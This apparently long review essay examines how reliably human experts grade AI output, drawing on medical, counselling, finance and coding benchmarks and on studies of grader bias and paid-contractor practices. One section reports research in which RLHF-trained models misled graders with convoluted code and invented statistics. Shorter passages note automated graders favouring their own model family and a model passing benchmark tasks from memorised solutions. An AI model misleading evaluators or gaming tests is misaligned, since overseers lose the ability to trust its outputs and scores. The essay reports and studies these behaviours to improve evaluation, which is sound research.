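The researchers separately took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts to rate how serious its failures were. The most common answer was that the work was acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of ratings called it bad or catastrophic. In 23% of ratings, however, the expert considered GPT-5's work better. That option was worded as a disagreement with the original grader, so the experts could infer the earlier verdict, which may have made some of them reluctant to reverse it.

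### One criterion at a time in medicine

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice from chatbots, physicians decide whether a reply meets a single criterion, such as one about referring emergencies, rather than giving an overall verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion. Most combinations had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Because 77% of all decisions were "met", two physicians who guessed "met" at that rate would agree 65% of the time, which puts kappa at only about 0.4.

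In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 such decisions, slightly less than in the original. Kappa was higher, at 0.512, because the physicians gave the two possible verdicts almost equally often, so chance agreement was only about 50%. When the researchers combined the criteria into a score for each case, with 1 for a perfect answer, the two physicians' scores differed by 0.235 on average.

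Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of their disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion and the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

The paper attributes the 81.8% remainder to physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and to each physician's own inconsistency. This overstates both, because the statistical model has no term for the quality of the reply, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad replies, on which physicians agree. Given that pairs of physicians disagreed 22% of the time, these differences probably account for roughly a quarter of the remainder.

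### Scores on longer scales

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts score 18 Japanese-language sessions in which one AI model counselled another. Eight to ten experts scored each session from 1 to 5 on five qualities. For four of these, including empathy and overall quality, the ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26, so about 74% to 80% of the variation in scores came from something other than differences between the sessions.

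The ICC was 0.03 for the fifth quality, how well the counsellor softened "sustain talk" (a client's arguments against changing). The simulated clients were so compliant that they made few such arguments, which left the experts little to judge.

The paper also gives reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged scores on the first four qualities. It calls these figures descriptive because not every expert scored every session. They are probably too high for the averages the study used, because the Spearman–Brown formula produces them for a panel of 15 graders and a typical session had nine. For nine graders, the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76. The experts knew the three AI counsellors only as Moon, Star and Sun, but each name always referred to the same counsellor, so an expert who scored several sets of sessions could form an opinion of Star and carry it from one set to the next.

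In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025), five people scored 1,050 answers about the annual reports of large American technology companies. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.071 to 0.125, depending on the model and the criterion, so the graders agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Even on factual accuracy, alpha never exceeded 0.101. The results section calls the graders experts, but the paper's list of limitations says their backgrounds were in engineering and language processing, not financial analysis, so the study is weak evidence about financial professionals. The graders also gave most models averages near 4 out of 5. If the answers were all about equally good, there were few real differences in quality for the graders to agree on.

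Two studies in which experts graded people's conversations found more agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) recruited two education specialists to score how well people resolved conflicts and managed projects while working with simulated AI teammates. About a quarter of the 373 conversations received two ratings. After several rounds of calibration, in which graders compare their scores and clarify the rubric, kappa was between 0.45 and 0.64. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts 21 questions about 200 exchanges in which one person offered another support. The weighted kappa for a typical question was 0.58, but values ranged from 0.11 to 0.84.

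The figures in the table are not a ranking, because they all depend on the mix of items as well as on the graders.

| Study | What experts graded | Experts per item | Result | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | A model's work against a professional's | 3 | 70.8% agreement | Not corrected for chance; half credit for ties |
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | One criterion of a medical reply | 2 to 5 | Unanimous on 77.5% | Not corrected for chance; 77% of verdicts positive |
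| *JHealthBench-L* | One criterion of a medical reply | 2 | Kappa 0.512 | Only two physicians |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Counselling sessions between AI models | 8 to 10 | ICC 0.20 to 0.26; 0.03 on one scale | Differences in strictness lower the ICC |
| Mohsin | Answers about annual reports | 5 | Alpha −0.071 to 0.125 | Graders were not financial analysts |
| Globerson and colleagues | People's conversations with AI teammates | 2 | Kappa 0.45 to 0.64 | Not AI output; mixes plain and weighted kappa |
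| Kumar and colleagues | People's supportive messages | 3 | Weighted kappa 0.11 to 0.84 | Not AI output; scales of three to seven points |

### What raises or lowers agreement

Experts agree most easily about work that is clearly good or clearly bad. In HealthBench, physicians split on 1.9% of cases where the reply's pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% of cases where it was below 50%. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a pass rate near 50% requires some physicians to disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out the verdict being analyzed. The pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. They also cite research in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance on breast biopsies overall and 48% on borderline cases.

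Agreement on a benchmark can change as models improve, even if the graders stay the same. In the original GDPval paper, the best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals, which is close to even. In a later conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, the top model's rate was roughly 74%. Chance agreement rises as well, because two graders who each favored the model at random 74% of the time would agree on 62% of comparisons if none were ties.

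The wording of a criterion can also greatly affect agreement. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed well on whether a reply offered practical advice (a weighted kappa of 0.77) or asked about the other person's experiences (0.76), both of which are visible in the text. Agreement fell to 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences, because the experts had to infer what the writer meant and how the reader would take it. A lawyer grading a memo would face the same difference between "states the filing deadline" and "shows sound judgment".

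Wording had a smaller effect in HealthBench. Physicians disagreed more often about criteria that called for a value judgment, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas used three AI models to classify the criteria, and the models' classifications agreed only moderately. HealthBench's criteria had also been through a consensus process, which may have removed the vaguest wording.

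Gaps in the task had a clearer effect. Physicians had separately marked which HealthBench conversations lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, and which involved questions that medicine has not settled. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 compared with conversations that had neither. Unsettled medical questions left the odds almost unchanged, with an odds ratio of 1.01. Physicians can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty, but if the patient's age is missing, one may picture a child and another an adult. Even so, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so rewriting the prompts would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

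The evidence on calibration is weaker, because none of these studies compared calibrated and uncalibrated graders on the same material. Kiuchi and colleagues did not try to align their experts' use of the scales and found low reliability, while Globerson and colleagues held several rounds of calibration and found moderate agreement. However, the two studies also differed in their material, rubrics and raters. Mohsin's graders had calibrated on a standard rubric, and their agreement was still close to chance. Kiuchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had trained for about 40 hours to score counselling sessions reached only fair reliability on some scales. Calibration can also make graders agree on a mistaken reading of the rubric, which raises kappa but not accuracy.

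Choosing medical specialists as graders has no demonstrated benefit either. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 26 specialties and found no reliable difference between any two. Physicians who graded within their own specialty seemed to disagree as often as those who graded outside it. But the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they usually graded, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

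An organiser with a small budget might want to pay for second opinions only on items likely to divide experts. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict those items from features such as length and wording. Given one case that split the physicians and one that didn't, their best method identified the split case 58% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A more elaborate method, based on numerical representations of the full text, did no better than chance.

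### Whether an expert repeats her own verdict

Two experts may disagree because they hold different standards or because each would give a different verdict on another day. Suppose two lawyers disagree on 25% of memos. If each almost always repeats her own verdict when she grades a memo again, they need to discuss what a good memo is. If each reverses herself on 20% of memos, they need more time per memo or several readings.

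The studies of AI output don't report how consistently one expert grades the same work twice. GDPval had three different people grade each result. The HealthBench analysis couldn't separate a physician's inconsistency from her particular reaction to a case. Kiuchi and colleagues measured repeatability only for automated graders, each of which scored every session three times. ICCs across those runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the quality it was scoring. The study doesn't show whether the experts would have been more consistent.

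### Expert panels as the yardstick for automated graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often want to replace most of it with an automated grader. They usually test whether the grader agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, against 70.8% between humans. If chance agreement is about 50%, this five-point gap means the automated grader achieved only three-quarters of the humans' agreement beyond chance. It also agreed with experts less often about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, a pattern that Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models favour their own output.

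Medical benchmarks usually report a statistic called macro-F1. For two graders, F1 for the verdict "met" is

F1 = 2M / (2M + D)

Here M is the number of criteria that both mark as met, and D is the number on which they differ. F1 for "not met" replaces M with the number that both mark as not met. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 values, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. Suppose two physicians judge 100 criteria. They mark the same 70 as met and the same 10 as not met, and differ on the other 20. They agree on 80% of the criteria, but F1 is 0.875 for "met" and 0.50 for "not met", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.69.

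GPT-4.1 scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 against HealthBench's physicians, about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. If both graders mark the same share of criteria as met, pure guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus one. Under that condition, a score of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.42.

Benchmark designers treat a physician's verdict as the correct answer in these tests. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses the decisions of physicians or groups of experts as the target. *LiveMedBench* (2026) calculates agreement between two physicians on 50 cases by labelling one "ground truth" and the other "predictor". Swapping the two gives the same macro-F1, so the labels don't indicate which physician is right.

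Scoring an automated grader by how often it agrees with experts can't show that it is more accurate than they are. If a panel is right on 85% of items, a flawless grader will score only 85%, while a grader that reproduces all the panel's verdicts, including the mistakes, will score 100%. For example, if five employment lawyers all remember an outdated time limit, a grader that looks up the current statute will lose points for disagreeing with them.

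Without an independent answer key, the agreement rate doesn't show whether an automated grader is skilled or just imitates the human graders. Suppose GDPval's human graders are each right 82% of the time, ties are rare, and the automated grader's errors are independent of theirs. Its 65.7% agreement with them then implies that it is right about 74% of the time. If it shares some of their errors, the same agreement rate implies a lower accuracy.

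A grader fitted to experts' scores is more likely to imitate the experts. Globerson and colleagues had an AI model score each turn of a conversation, then trained a regression on the human ratings to convert those scores into an overall grade. They tested each conversation with a regression trained on the others, which guards against memorising individual ratings but not against learning a bias common to all of them. The resulting grader agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other, but it would have done so even if their standards were mistaken.

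Comparisons between automated graders and human experts can also hold the two to different standards. *JHealthBench-L* uses the two physicians' macro-F1 with each other, 0.756, as its reference line, but scores automated graders against an adjudicated standard that settles the physicians' disagreements. The physicians themselves scored 0.858 and 0.898 against that standard, though they had an advantage because it incorporates their own verdicts. An automated grader that scored 0.80 would clear the reference line while doing worse than either physician. An adjudicator who rules only on disagreements also leaves in the standard any mistake that both physicians made.

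On 52 cases that overlapped with the original HealthBench data, the researchers could compare automated graders directly with individual physicians. The automated graders' macro-F1 ranged from 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. Kumar and colleagues' comparison is uneven in a similar way to the Japanese one. They measured an AI model's agreement with the median of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's score, but measured the experts' agreement with one another individually. The model's slightly higher median kappa (0.60, against 0.58 for the experts) therefore doesn't show that it grades better than an expert.

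*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians independently graded answers to 159 questions. The researchers then scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling the criteria on which those two disagreed, so no physician was scored against their own verdict. They accepted the automated grader if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average score. The second condition is easier to meet in a smaller study because the interval is wider, so a poor grader is more likely to pass when tested on fewer questions.

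Even an imperfect panel can reveal that an automated grader applies a different standard. All four AI models in the counselling study scored overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points on the five-point scale. In their comments, the experts criticised premature advice and shallow responses to emotion, while the models' explanations often included praise for a respectful tone and an orderly structure. Claude Opus 4.8's average score for partnership was within 0.02 points of the panel's, so a developer who checked only partnership would have missed its gap of more than a point on overall quality.

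## What pushes graders in one direction

Agreement among experts doesn't show whether they share a bias. To find out, researchers change one feature of an output, such as its tone or stated author, and measure how much the grades change. Several such experiments have found large shifts. Most of the graders were students or crowdworkers (people who do short online jobs that require no professional knowledge), so the experiments don't show how large these biases are among paid professionals.

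### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose lawyers give long memos higher marks than short ones. The lawyers may be biased towards length, or the long memos may cover more of the law. An experimenter can separate these explanations by writing two versions of one memo, with the same rules, deadline and advice, and adding 300 words of padding to the second. Half the lawyers, picked at random, grade the short version and the rest grade the long one. If, over many such memos, the short versions average 72 out of 100 and the long versions average 78, the padding raises the average mark by six points.

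To test for an effect of order in a pairwise comparison, an organiser can use the same two memos and show memo X first to half the lawyers and second to the rest. If X wins 65% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the fair result is the average, 55%, and position moves it by ten points either way. An organiser who always showed X first would publish 65%. Showing each order equally often removes the bias from the average even if nobody measures it.

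An experimenter can test whether the stated author affects grades by changing only the author label on the same text. Tone is harder to isolate, because rewriting a memo to sound more confident may also add claims that the original avoided. The experimenter then needs an independent count of the mistakes in each version.

### Planted errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure specificity, the share of bad items that a grader fails. Suppose a lawyer takes 40 sound memos and changes the filing deadline in 20 of them from two years to three. A grader who doesn't know about the changes fails 13 of the altered memos and passes 18 of the others, so her specificity for this mistake is 65% and her sensitivity is 90%. Without the unaltered memos, a grader who failed everything would get a perfect score. Twenty altered memos are too few for a precise answer, since the margin of error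 around 65% is about 21 points.

The result applies only to the kind of error the lawyer planted. A grader who catches wrong deadlines may still miss a weak argument, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to see than planted ones. A grader who finds several planted errors may also start looking for more, so the test may overstate how careful she usually is.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a crude version of this test on crowdworkers, sometimes pairing a normal response with one that the same model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention, though noticing this kind of mismatch doesn't require expertise.

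The crowdworkers also marked the mismatched responses as factually wrong or self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the request. One obvious flaw apparently lowered their opinion of the rest of the response, which psychologists call a halo effect. If experts do the same, the scores on a ten-criterion rubric aren't independent, because one bad impression can lower several of them.

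### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions that asked for a cautious or an authoritative tone. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each output and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because changing the tone might change the true number of errors, the three researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

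| Tone requested | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers spread their own small sample over five sets of instructions, so each set had only about 60 outputs and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance. The researchers concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, and note that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

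Complex language did not significantly affect the crowdworkers' factual verdicts. The crowdworkers gave longer responses higher overall scores until the responses became repetitive, but the researchers did not vary length on its own, so the higher scores may not reflect a bias toward length.

Overall quality scores were a poor guide to factual accuracy. On a five-point scale, a refusal lowered the score far more than a factual error did. One group of crowdworkers went through a list of possible errors before giving overall scores, and their scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of a group that never saw the list. A rubric can therefore change a grader's general opinion of a memo, which makes overall scores from projects with different rubrics hard to compare.

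The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes reading two responses and answering seven questions about each. A lawyer who already knows the correct deadline may notice a false one however confidently the memo states it. On points she would need to look up, she may be misled as easily as the crowdworkers were. The responses came from 2023 models such as Llama 2, so the error rates themselves are out of date.

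### Outputs trained to win approval

If people tend to approve persuasive mistakes, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may train a model to make more of them, even if the developer doesn't intend it. In RLHF, people rate the model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

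Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged language models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The graders, 35 Upwork freelancers who were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it to check. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could count the graders' mistakes.

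| Task | Graders' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the programming task, the students' specificity fell from about 70% to 52%. If half of a model's programs were wrong, that fall would add nine points to its score even if the programs hadn't improved. The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 points, while the programs hardly became more correct.

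The programs from after training had more tangled logic, which made them hard to check by reading, and they often passed the three to five simple tests that a student had time to write. Laziness doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from before training failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments.

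Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that flaws in the training setup had probably caused much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw an extract too short for it to work out the answers to 86–88% of the questions, so it could gain little except by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the experiment with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators also work with limited information.

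The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the graders still accepted far more wrong answers from one model than from another. In an evaluation, specificity measured on one model's outputs may therefore not hold for the next model, even with the same graders.

### Labels that name the author

Many people give a text lower marks if they believe an AI wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. The raters could not tell AI text from human text without labels, but when they saw labels, they preferred text marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%. The preference remained when the researchers swapped the labels, so the raters were responding to the label rather than the writing.

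More recently, *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reported a similar bias in judgments of literary passages, based on 2,780 human responses and the choices of 13 AI models. Without labels, the AI models chose the AI-written passage 49.4% of the time. Changing the wording of the labels, for example to "written by an award-winning AI", did not remove the bias. The author's name therefore still needs to be hidden when automated graders replace human ones.

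The bias may depend on what readers think they are comparing. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), telling readers whether a person or an AI wrote each synopsis lowered the scores of AI-written synopses for readability, clarity and attractiveness, while the scores of human-written ones stayed about the same. When the researchers told readers that an AI had written all the synopses, though people had written half of them, readability and clarity scores fell for both kinds but attractiveness scores rose.

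These experiments used general or literary writing, so they don't show how an accountant would react to a spreadsheet labelled as AI-made. But a similar bias could affect GDPval's comparisons between models and professionals, because the blinding was imperfect. If graders recognised a model's work in 40% of comparisons, and recognition lowered its chance of winning by 15 percentage points, its published win rate would be six points too low. The bias would largely cancel out in a comparison between two AI models, unless one was easier to recognise.

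### AI suggestions shown before grading

Organisers sometimes save money by asking people to review an AI model's verdicts instead of reaching their own. This can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, people labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while other groups first saw the themes GPT-4 had suggested.

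Without GPT-4's suggestions, the majority's themes overlapped with the model's by 40%. With the suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The researchers then treated the human labels as the correct answers and scored GPT-4 against them. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen the suggestions.

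People probably moved towards whichever suggestions they saw, though the suggestions may also have helped them find themes they would otherwise have missed. In a second test, with suggestions from Meta's Llama model, Llama's F1 also rose to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against people who had seen its suggestions. Yet GPT-4's and Llama's themes matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62. If both groups had simply been moving towards the correct themes, they should not have matched two such different sets so closely.

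Anchoring also makes graders look more reliable. When all five people had to agree before a theme counted, the overlap with GPT-4 was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. In three of the four comparisons with unaided workers, people who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers. An organiser who checked only agreement and confidence would conclude that the suggestions had improved the grading. People who saw suggestions also took longer, partly because they had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

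Choosing themes for a conversation is more subjective than checking a filing deadline, and Schroeder and colleagues say specialists might resist the AI's suggestions more. That resistance may fade during a long job. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), an earlier study of people assigning topics to text, annotators at first questioned the AI's rather general labels but grew more comfortable with them over time. An organiser can avoid the problem by collecting each expert's verdict before showing her the AI's.

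### Estimating several biases at once

An experiment that changes one feature measures one bias. A regression can estimate several from a single set of grades. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute describe a general method for this. They designed it to check automated graders, but it also works for a panel of experts. Their examples add one or two terms at a time, and together the terms give

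tendency towards a high score = average + grader + system + (grader × system) + item + b × length

The grader term is leniency, the opposite of severity in a Rasch model. The system term measures how much better or worse one AI model's outputs score than another's, and the item term measures whether a question tends to produce high or low scores. The grader × system term measures whether a particular grader favours a particular model. The last term adds b for each extra unit of length. Thresholds then turn the sum into a grade, as in the Rasch model.

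Suppose lawyers pass 50% of model X's memos and 71% of model Y's, a gap of 0.9 in log-odds. Y's memos are 300 words longer on average, and in the regression each extra 100 words adds 0.2. Length then accounts for 0.6 of the gap and leaves 0.3, so Y's memos would pass about 57% of the time if they were as short as X's.

That correction is fair only if the extra words are padding. If Y's memos are longer because they cover an exception that X's leave out, the correction removes credit that Y deserves. A regression on ordinary grades can show that graders reward length, but an organiser needs an experiment with padded memos or an independent check of the memos' quality to tell whether they are wrong to do so. The memos from each model must also vary in length, or the analyst can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model.

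Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each term instead of a single estimate. A range that excludes zero is evidence of a difference. They suggest treating a difference between graders as too small to matter if its whole range lies within a narrow band, such as −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. For a memo with an even chance of passing, a shift of 0.18 changes that chance by about 4.5 percentage points.

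The method can also help explain poor agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average leniency from the predicted scores. The graders had mostly disagreed about how high to score, not which answers were better. An organiser with this result could adjust for leniency instead of replacing the graders.

All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without showing how common any bias is. The regression also can't distinguish a preference shared by the whole expert panel from a difference in quality. If every lawyer likes model Y's confident tone, the system term rises just as it would if model Y's work were better. Adding a measure of confidence to the regression would help only if the memos' confidence varied separately from their quality.

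### What happens in paid grading work

The crowdworkers and students in these experiments knew that researchers were studying their answers. Contractors on a large commercial project may work differently. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that several contractors had been fired for using AI to do their work. They rated ChatGPT's answers to help improve OpenAI's models rather than to score a published evaluation, but two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which also recruits experts for grading studies.

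IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarises Cox's article in detail. Some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time" and often lost their places for it. Mercor replied that it enforces its ban on AI use and removes experts after confirming a violation.

The rules for catching contractors who use AI have obvious gaps. Reviewers aren't allowed to use AI-detection software, which the guidelines describe as unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive phrasing, frequent em dashes and unusually fast work, and judge the overall pattern. A grader can avoid all of these signs by copying a chatbot's verdict, writing the comment herself and waiting before submitting, while a careful grader may show one of them just because she likes em dashes. The number of contractors removed therefore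 doesn't show how many use AI.

Using a chatbot could make an expert more accurate on points she would otherwise have guessed, but when several members of a small panel use the same one, their independent errors can become shared errors. If two of three lawyers copy the chatbot's verdict, that verdict always wins the vote, and the panel's agreement rises even when the chatbot is wrong. If the chatbot also favours outputs from its own model family, the panel will too.

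Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material. The contractor may be right. If 10% of all verdicts are random, a model that should win 70% of its comparisons wins 68%, and if 10% are deliberately reversed, it wins 66%.

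On a panel of three, the same behaviour is much more damaging. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If one of them starts choosing at random, the panel is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single conscientious grader. If she instead judges as accurately as the others but picks the answer she thinks is worse, the panel's accuracy falls to about 70%.

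Neither news report gives an error rate, and a few anonymous accounts can't show how many grades were affected. Organisers could estimate this by planting errors in live work, though a contractor who picks pass or fail at random would still catch about half of them.

Time pressure can cause both noise and bias. A hurried grader misses some errors by chance, which is noise. But missing an error usually leads her to pass the output, so haste probably makes her more lenient, especially with long outputs. Wen and colleagues' freelancers had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), and they used all of it. In GDPval, a single comparison took more than an hour on average. None of these studies gave similar graders different amounts of time for the same work, so they don't show how much an extra hour would improve accuracy.

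Pay can also affect what graders report. A flat fee per item rewards speed, because a grader who halves her time per item doubles her hourly earnings. An organiser can reward correct answers only if they are already known, and even then the payments can encourage graders to overstate their confidence. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid students $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. With 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. A student who thought she had a 60% chance of being right could expect $5.80 if she claimed to be certain, $3.20 if she claimed 75% confidence and $2 if she answered "unsure". The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

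## Audits of test material that experts had approved

Planted errors show only whether graders catch the mistakes researchers thought to plant. To find out which real mistakes experts miss, researchers can recheck material that experts have already approved, such as a test question and its answer key, more thoroughly. Audits of four well-known benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 imply that between a sixth and two-fifths of the material in question was faulty, although the auditors counted faults differently.

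Approving a test differs slightly from grading because the expert judges a question instead of a model's answer. But mistakes in approval directly affect scores, because if the answer key is wrong, every correct answer is marked as a failure.

### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from a report of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that decide whether its change passes. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so a test may require something that isn't in the report. One task came from a report that a setting in the machine-learning library scikit-learn had no effect. To pass, the model's code had to issue a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the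 model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the company's attempt to remove such tasks with the help of 93 software developers. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and applicants had to pass a test based on them. Three developers then separately rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings, so a single 2 was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

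The rule discards some sound tasks in order to catch more bad ones. If each developer wrongly flagged 20% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the three together would remove 49% of them. OpenAI conceded that its filter was probably too strict but wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained.

### What three developers missed

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked for features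 that the task description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Few of those can be impossible, since o3 solved them, but their tests may accept wrong solutions.

The developers could have seen some of these faults in 2024. In a task from pylint, a program that checks code for errors, the test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description. A model that solves the problem but names its function differently fails. Comparing the test with the description reveals this, and the scikit-learn task that OpenAI published as a warning had a very similar fault. A task from the algebra library SymPy is harder to judge, because the original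 code change fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. A developer would have had to work out which test belonged to which problem.

Failed runs make such faults easier to notice because they contain valid solutions that the tests reject. A developer who sees only the official solution has to imagine other valid ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 82 faults its engineers could have found without the models' attempts.

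Some of the benchmark's solutions were also in models' training data, which no one could have discovered by reading the tasks. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it. Unfair tests lower a model's score and memorised solutions raise it, so the two problems partly hide each other.

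The audit also gives a rough estimate of how well the original screening worked. If 16.4% of all 540 or so approved tasks were faulty, about 88 bad tasks got through. If every task that OpenAI discarded was really bad, the teams of three caught 93% of bad tasks, and if only half were, they caught 87%. If the developers' errors were independent, a single developer would have caught between 49% and 59%. The team rates are respectable, but bad tasks were so common in the original set that missing about one in ten of them left about one in six approved tasks faulty.

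### Questions chosen because models failed them

Benchmark designers can also unintentionally concentrate errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions that Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety collected from nearly 1,000 experts. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and could become co-authors of the paper.

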